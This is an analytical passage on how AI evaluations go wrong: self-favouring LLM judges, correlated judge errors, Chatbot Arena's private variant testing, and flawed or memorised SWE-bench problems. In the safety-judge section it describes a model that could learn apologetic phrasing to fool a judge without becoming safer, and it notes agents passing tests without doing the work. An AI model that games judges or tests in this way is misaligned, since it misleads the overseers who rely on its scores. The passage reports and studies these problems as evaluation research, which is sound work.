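UXBench also includes pairwise comparisons on 500 cases. As judge, GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 between 75.8% and 83.2% of the wins against Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the match-ups had two judges, each with a conflict of interest. A few percent of the results were ties.

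| Match-up | Judge | First model wins | Second model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.1 v Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.1 v Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | 83.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.1 v Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro v Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro v Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.2% | 24.4% |

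Hong and colleagues conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 under-rates its own family. It preferred every rival's answers to its own, but it still rated its own more favorably than the rivals' judges did. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides better evidence. The team's trained judge passed 36.0% of Sonnet's answers and 37.1% of GPT-5.1's, nearly a tie, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.1 79.2% of the wins. That looks like real under-rating, provided the trained judge is right about the two models.

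### Bias or quality

A high win rate does not prove bias, because the favoured model may be better. The match-up between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative because the two judges' verdicts conflict. At least one judge is badly wrong about what users want, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which.

*Who Judges Matters* proposes separating the two explanations by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. This is better than the usual measure, which compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. In the paper's study of four open-weight families (models that anyone can download), the usual measure mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95.

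The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and other families' answers an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. But the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's lift over the other judges was 7.6 points. The Yi judge appeared fair by the usual measure, giving its own family 49.7% and the others about 50%. That measure missed its lift, also 7.6 points, because Yi's answers were weak and the other judges gave them only 42.1%.

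All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On 248 items where two researchers had agreed on the better answer, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. But the researchers agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so they could still have missed small differences in quality.

By the same reasoning, the UXBench results count against GPT-5.2 as a judge. It put the GPT models 30 points ahead of the Gemini models, while no other judge put them more than four ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments are harder to interpret. It strongly preferred its own answers, yet it split the wins almost evenly between the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. It may favour its own answers but not those of other Gemini models, or it may really be much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

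The team's trained judge passes 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 37.1% of GPT-5.1's. But this judge isn't neutral either, because the team built it on Hunyuan 3, Tencent's own model, before training it on about 17,000 user reactions. Among the 17 models that all four judges scored, Hunyuan 3 Preview came 16th with GPT-5.2 as judge, 14th with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ninth with the trained judge. Favouritism could explain the higher rank, but Hunyuan also came ninth with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, and one model is weak evidence.

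The trained judge's accuracy on the first task also doesn't carry over to the others. With a specificity of 72.4%, the judge would wrongly pass about 28% of bad replies, so even a model that gave only bad replies should score about 28%. Yet on the complaints task no model scored above 12.8%. The judge must be much stricter there than it was on the answers used to test it, and nobody has measured how many good replies it rejects.

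Blind human verdicts on the disputed pairs would settle more than another AI judge could. Hong and colleagues had five people compare answers, but in samples of only 30 pairs, and the two match-ups they named involved only Gemini models and ByteDance's Doubao. If Chinese-speaking users compared a few hundred pairs of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answers without knowing which model wrote which, their verdicts would show which judge is more accurate. Where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, researchers can check for self-preference without a human panel.

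### Why a model might favour its own text

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models could recognise their own text and that better recognition was correlated with stronger self-preference. A judge may therefore identify its own work and then reward it, although a correlation can't establish that order.

Familiarity is a simpler explanation. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it may give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to it. In *Who Judges Matters*, answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per word or part of a word, as answers from other families. Accounting for predictability cut the family effect by 61%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant, so familiarity probably isn't the full explanation.

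In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices that involved no writing of their own. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, and then all ten scored the choices without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores. This effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the choices. At least 81% of those two judges' ratings on each criterion fell on two neighbouring scores. Excluding judges after the fact calls for caution, but a second analysis that kept all ten also found no significant self-preference.

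When the researchers then added labels, a set of choices marked "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than one marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Leaderboards can avoid this effect by hiding names, but familiar wording is harder to hide. That may be why hiding names barely reduced self-preference in the medical evaluation described earlier.

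### CyclicJudge and the rotation of judges

UXBench mostly compares judges on match-ups in which they have a stake. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used a more complete design. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and each graded all five sets of answers. Each column below gives one judge's average marks out of ten.

| Model graded | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All judges |
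|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude each came first with at least one judge. Self-preference can't explain all of this, since Llama ranked Claude first and Claude ranked Gemini first. The top three were also very close overall, with only 0.03 points between Gemini and GPT-5.2, so small differences between judges were enough to change the winner. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge, but the other four judges ranked it last.

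More questions won't fix a bad choice of judge. Zhu and colleagues show this by splitting the uncertainty in a model's average score into separate parts. If K judges come at random from a panel of T, the part due to the choice of judges is

V = (σ² / K) × (T − K) / (T − 1)

where σ² measures how widely the judges' average marks for that model differ. The number of questions does not appear in the formula. For GPT-5.2's answers, picking one judge at random typically moves the score by about 0.58 points, while all the other sources of variation together move it by about 0.13. Some of the larger figure is general leniency, which raises every model's score and leaves the order alone.

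V falls to zero when K equals T, meaning the whole panel takes part. Having every judge grade every answer is expensive, so CyclicJudge rotates the judges instead, which costs the same as using one. With 80 questions and five judges, the program shuffles the questions and gives each judge 16. If two judges mark half a point above the panel's average and the others mark low enough to balance them, the differences cancel in the final score.

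To test the method, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their full set of grades, with five verdicts per question. With a single judge, the winner differed from the full panel's 51% of the time. Rotation cut this to 20%. Having all five judges grade the same answer to each question did slightly worse than rotation, at 27%, because the five verdicts covered only one answer instead of five.

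These figures measure agreement with the panel, not with people. Rotating the judges spreads self-preference but doesn't remove it, because each of the five models was one of its own judges and so got some help. A model outside the panel would get none, and a developer with two models on the panel might get twice as much. *Who Judges Matters* found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise results, compared with a panel that weighted every model family equally.

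### When judges share their mistakes

Pooling works best when judges make different mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is ρ (rho), a standard approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because at that correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

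*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different developers, so choosing the best model from each company doesn't guarantee independence. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

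A bias that every judge shares is worse, because it pushes the average in one direction without causing disagreement that would reveal it. The majority vote in the Singapore study failed this way. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a vote.

### Examples in the judge's prompt

The same model can also judge differently when its instructions change. Many prompts include a few graded examples to show the judge what to do. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) varied how many of those examples were marked "accept". Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checked another model's answers to questions about short videos against reference answers.

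Measured accuracy on one benchmark was 82.2% with three accepted examples and one rejected, but averaged 55.4% with the other mixes, a difference of 26.8 points. On a second benchmark, the difference was 15.6 points. Three rejected examples and one accepted did not produce a matching drop in accuracy.

The answering model also saw the examples, so they might have improved its answers. To rule that out, Ahmad and colleagues checked 200 answers that were identical under every prompt. People accepted 56.5% of them. The judge accepted 86.0% with the accept-heavy examples and 58.0% with the reject-heavy ones.

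With one balanced set, the judge accepted 55.5% of the answers, almost exactly the human rate, but only because the 40 answers it wrongly accepted nearly offset the 42 it wrongly rejected. With the accept-heavy set, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. That gives a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 24%, close to the figures for a typical judge in the Singapore study.

The evidence comes from one small judge and a single accept-heavy set, which also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the question types could not explain so large a jump, and they are probably right, since accuracy differed by only about nine points between types. It is unknown whether larger judges respond the same way. Anyone publishing a score can still easily reduce the risk by balancing the examples and reporting results for several sets.

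### AI judges in safety evaluation

Developers also use AI judges to decide whether a model's answers are safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found in *Safer or Luckier?* that these verdicts change with superficial features of an answer, such as apologetic or wordy phrasing. A published safety score may therefore reflect a model's phrasing as well as its safety.

Suppose two models each give harmful help in response to 20% of dangerous requests. The first gives it plainly, and the judge catches 90% of those answers. The second apologises before helping, and the judge catches only 50%. Ignoring false alarms, the reported harm rates are 18% for the first model and 10% for the second, so the second looks almost twice as safe although the two are equally dangerous. If its developer then trains it on the same judge's verdicts, it may learn to apologise more without becoming any safer.

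*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied similar cues in general-purpose grading, using seven judges and 4,500 questions. Some changes left the answer as it was and only added a cue, such as "GPT-2:" in front of it or a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them.

They also examined the internal activity of three of the judges and found that each kind of cue shifted it in a characteristic direction. Pushing the activity in that direction reproduced the biased scores on clean answers, and pushing it back made the scores fairer. The same signals helped predict bad verdicts on unfamiliar benchmarks. Given one verdict that a cue had lowered and one that it hadn't, a method using these signals would pick out the lowered one about 82% of the time, against 63% for a method that used only the text.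 This method needs access to the judge's internals, which outside users of commercial models don't have.

### Anthropic's self-rated index

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings.

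The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings draw on internal records such as Slack messages.

The rater, Claude, is thus also the subject of the measurement. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, since Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have graded other Claude models too harshly in UXBench. But the February figure limits how often the rater could have wrongly marked ordinary tasks as led by Claude. If it had done so for 10% of them, the February figure would have been about 10% or more. This argument assumes that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

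It is also weaker for August, when far more of the work was near the boundary. According to Mint, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was rated level 3, just below the level that counts as leading. If the rater mistook one level-3 task in ten for level 4 and never made the opposite mistake, the true share led by Claude would be about 19% instead of 26%. That would still be a large rise since February.

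An outside check would start with a random sample of tasks from both months. At least two people who don't work for Anthropic would rate each task without seeing Claude's rating, and they would need to read the underlying records, because a summary written by Claude could carry the same bias. Their ratings would show how often Claude confuses levels 3 and 4, and how often people do. The auditors would also have to check whether work that leaves little trace in Slack is missing from the sample.

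Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's view that other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with validation by third parties. Similar figures from other companies would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether Anthropic's figure is right. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to host could check it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they would have access to internal data and systems comparable to what employees have, which should be enough to draw the sample and rate it themselves.

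## Chatbot Arena: human votes in place of an AI judge

When two AI judges disagree, blind human verdicts can show which one to trust. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, has collected such verdicts since 2023. Its voters are people, so they have no model family of their own to favour.

Researchers have therefore used the site's ranking as the human standard for checking AI judges. The length correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* counted as an improvement because it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to the Arena's. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) note in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* that the AI-judged benchmark Arena-Hard is meant to approximate the Arena's votes. If the votes are biased, an AI judge can do well in these comparisons by having the same bias.

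### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers, labelled Model A and Model B, from models the site has picked. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. Visitors therefore can't favour a famous model unless they recognise its style. By early 2024 the site had more than 240,000 votes, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported good agreement between the public and expert raters.

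The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and converts each model's strength into points, on a scale like that of chess ratings. If model A leads model B by D points, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means about 51%.

### What voters reward

Human voters have some of the same weaknesses as AI judges. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured the effect of style by adding it to the rating formula. In simplified form, the formula becomes

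P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·Z)

Here β is a model's strength, Z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. For length, the difference is

Z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 words have a Z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 words have a Z of 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 words. The analysis also included headings, bold text and lists. The regression estimates β and γ together from the votes, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks the models by β alone, as if their answers had the same style.

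Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Like AlpacaEval's correction, the method may take away credit that longer answers deserve. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials next.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the adjustment. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. A positive tone still had a strong effect in the regression, which estimates tone and model strength separately, so the win rates probably aren't just due to better models being more cheerful. The tone labels came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this version of the human ranking partly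 depends on an AI judge.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI judges but did not significantly change crowd workers' verdicts. Arena has published a separate ranking for factual accuracy since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*.

### The two versions of Llama 4

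In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, but it had entered a different version in the Arena, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organisers said that Meta had customised this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the Arena.

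Nothing suggests that the votes were fake. People did prefer the experimental model's answers, but its rating was of little use for judging the model they could download. Part of that rating probably came from style, because the experimental version was one of the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for formatting, emojis and tone.

### Private tests and unequal data

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard had wider problems. The study covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

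Most seriously, Singh and colleagues found that some developers could privately test several unreleased variants under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

Developers also learn from the prompts that visitors send to their models. By the paper's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because many are sent again. In one sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

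To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard and tested its general knowledge with MMLU.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at Arena-style prompts without gaining any general knowledge.

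The paper also criticises how the site retired models. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, while the mix of prompts continues to change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

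### How luck favours the best of 27

Private testing can raise a published rating even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,200, and each gets 1,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error of a rating after n votes is about 347/√n points, which is about 11 points for each variant.

The probability that one variant's measured rating is less than x standard errors above its true level is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that this holds for all 27 is Φ(x)^27, which equals one half when x is about 1.95. On average, the highest rating is 2.0 standard errors above the true level, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of about 1,222 for a model whose true rating is 1,200.

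| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

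They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version. A developer who tests many variants can therefore gain by picking one that scored well by luck or one that voters prefer.

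### The organisers' reply

Arena replied that the paper greatly exaggerated the effect. The claimed 100-point gain came from a simulation, and its size depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which Singh and colleagues chose. The paper's figures also conflict, since it reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

The organisers' estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard-error formula gives about 14 points for equally good variants, and ties would lower that somewhat, so their estimate is plausible.

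They also argued that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. Suppose the best of the 27 variants gets another 2,000 votes after its release. Its early luck doesn't affect the new votes, so the rating from all 3,000 votes keeps only a third of the original excess, or about 7 points. If the site ignored the test votes, the excess would disappear.

New votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really do prefer. The organisers see nothing wrong with that because, in their view, a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena visitors, but less so if readers take the rating as a measure of general ability.

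The two sides report similar shares of open models in the Arena once the paper's open-weight models are included. The organisers put the share at 40.9%, while the paper gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%. The organisers accused the paper of putting the share of open models at 8.8%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models.

Their objection to the training experiment is stronger. Arena-Hard used GPT-4o as its judge, so the small model may have learned to write answers that score better with GPT-4o than with human voters. The close correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking and the Arena's doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with real voters.

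The organisers also denied favouring large companies. They said their rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter several variants if the site had capacity. They had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Willison was disappointed by the organisers' first response because it didn't address the selective publication. He argued that if developers can enter dozens of models and hide the weaker results, the site encourages them to game it and the public loses useful information.

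### The current rules

Arena still lets developers test several private variants. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the developer receives the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. If the model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. That reduces the effect of luck, but the public still can't see how many variants the developer tried or how the others scored.

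Another rule deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants a score before the full public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can run a new test.

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. Arena has adopted one, a public list of retired models. It has not adopted their two main proposals, to publish every private result and to set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

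Arena has slightly changed its rules on how often each model appears. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The later version says only that Arena may adjust the frequency for the sake of the leaderboard or the user experience. Arena says it reweights the votes so that uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but developers still get more data from models that appear more often.

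### The winner's curse in other benchmarks

A top score can be inflated by luck without any private tests. If many models of similar ability take the same benchmark, the one in first place probably had some luck with the questions. This is called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how large it is and subtract it from the score. Their method repeats the contest many times on smaller sets of questions:

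1. From the benchmark's N questions, a program draws m at random, with repeats allowed. The number m is N^0.9, rounded down, so a benchmark with 500 questions gives draws of 268.
2. The program ranks all the models on the drawn questions and finds the winner.
3. It subtracts the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the draw. The difference is an estimate of the winner's luck in that draw.
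4. It averages the differences over 5,000 draws and multiplies the result by √(m/N), because luck matters less with more questions.

The draws are smaller than the benchmark because two equally good models will usually have slightly different scores by accident, and a full-sized draw would tend to preserve that gap. In a smaller draw, chance outweighs the gap, so the models swap places more like they would on a new set of questions.

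Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, five of which appear in the table. The last column gives the number of models that the benchmark can't clearly separate from the leader because their plausible ranks overlap too much.

| Benchmark | Questions | Top score | Adjusted score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.78% | 82.93% | 19 of 81 |
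| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.00% | 65.93% | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.20% | 78.30% | 13 of 173 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 77.83% | 77.29% | 3 of 208 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.81% | 79.71% | 2 of 63 |

Across all 14, the adjustments to the top score ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the adjustment was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, which makes them weak evidence that the new leader was better.

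To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and tested it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and off by 0.73 points after it. In a simulation where they knew the true scores, the average excess fell from 1.41 points to 0.21.

The correction adjusts only for luck with the questions, and only among the models in the published results, so it can't account for 26 hidden variants. It also doesn't remove the bias of an AI judge, which matters for AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench.

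Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, based on the margins of error.

### Whose preferences the votes record

Human voting removes the conflict of interest that made UXBench's results hard to interpret, but people can also favour what is familiar. Some Arena chats don't start as a comparison between two anonymous models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of these into blind comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that visitors voting in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating formula.

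Arena's voters are also self-selected. Singh and colleagues say that these voters tend to be software developers, and that puzzles and mathematics are probably overrepresented as a result. One published set of 33,000 Arena conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of the study, prompts were also limited to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. A law firm choosing a model to review long contracts would learn little from the ranking, however many people had voted.

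In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which ranks models with an AI judge trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena says the text version predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading AI judges such as GPT-5, but the judge may also have learned voters' preference for long, cheerful answers. Researchers could test this by giving it pairs of answers in which the longer, friendlier one contains a factual error, and counting how often it picks the correct one.

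## SWE-bench and METR's time horizon: automated grading of AI agents

A software test runs a piece of code and checks whether the result is what the test's author expected, so length and tone don't affect the grade. Tests are therefore often used to grade AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. But a test may check for too much or too little, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work.

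### How SWE-bench scores a fix

One widely used benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built it from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They started with about 90,000 changes that people had proposed to those projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported problem and came with tests. The scoring works as follows:

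1. The agent receives the report of the problem and the project's code as it stood before a person fixed it. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code. A set of edits is called a patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check whether the patch solves the reported problem.
4. The program also runs tests that passed both before and after the human fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The median problem has 51 of these.
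5. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes, and an agent's score is the share of problems it solves.

Developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that is just as good may fail them. About 60% of the problems also have only one test for the reported issue itself, so an incomplete fix may pass.

### Screening the 500 problems

In 2024 OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench to remove its bad problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. Three developers rated each problem for unclear descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions, and OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings.

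By that standard, 61.1% of the problems had tests that might be unfair and 38.3% had unclear descriptions. In one problem, a user had reported that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model then doubled from 16% to 33.2%. If every discarded problem had been impossible, the score would have tripled to about 50%. By rough arithmetic, GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the discarded problems, so the screening removed some usable ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening was probably overzealous.

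The screening also had no scale for rating whether the tests would accept a bad patch. Developers rated whether the tests would reject a good one, but they could mention the opposite problem only in a general comment.

### OpenAI's audit of the hard problems

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were still flawed. OpenAI reported a much larger number in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The report covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they found.

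They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct patch didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working patch that used another name would fail.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
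- The other 7 had various problems that didn't fit either group.

OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions, although the breakdown clearly supports that for only 75.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the 138 problems for being hard to solve, and hard problems are more likely to be flawed. If the reviewers were right about the 82 problems they found flawed, at least 16.4% of all 500 problems are flawed.

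The true share could be higher, since this audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. The o3 model solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution, but they could still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

The reviewers' standards matter too. Brand and Denain checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid (35%, plus or minus about 15 points). Because all five systems had failed every problem in their sample, the share of invalid problems should have been at least as high as in OpenAI's. They also say they judged strictly, so the most likely explanation for their lower figure is that OpenAI's six engineers per problem found flaws that the smaller review missed.

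OpenAI had competing interests in the audit. It had helped create the benchmark, so the audit reflected badly on its earlier work, but it also sells models that compete on the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, notes in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. Retiring the benchmark was therefore a smaller loss for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

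### When a model has seen the answers

Tests that reject good patches make scores too low. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores too high. This can happen because the projects and the human fixes are public.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of the description and the fix word for word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code exactly. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which produced the correct fix for another problem after the prompt included a hint that made most of the fix easy to guess. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many of the 500 problems each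 model had seen.

Training exposure matters most when a test is unfair. A model can't work out an arbitrary function name from the description, but it may have seen the name in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't mention, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it.

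Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A model can sometimes guess a name, so memory probably doesn't explain all 31, but gains of that size are weak evidence of better programming.

Memorization could also reverse a ranking. Suppose 82 problems are unfair and 418 are fair. Model A solves 80% of the fair problems and none of the unfair ones, so it scores about 67%. Model B solves only 76% of the fair problems but has memorized enough to pass 31 of the unfair ones, so it scores about 70% and ranks above A, even though A is better at programming.

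### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI released this harder benchmark, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

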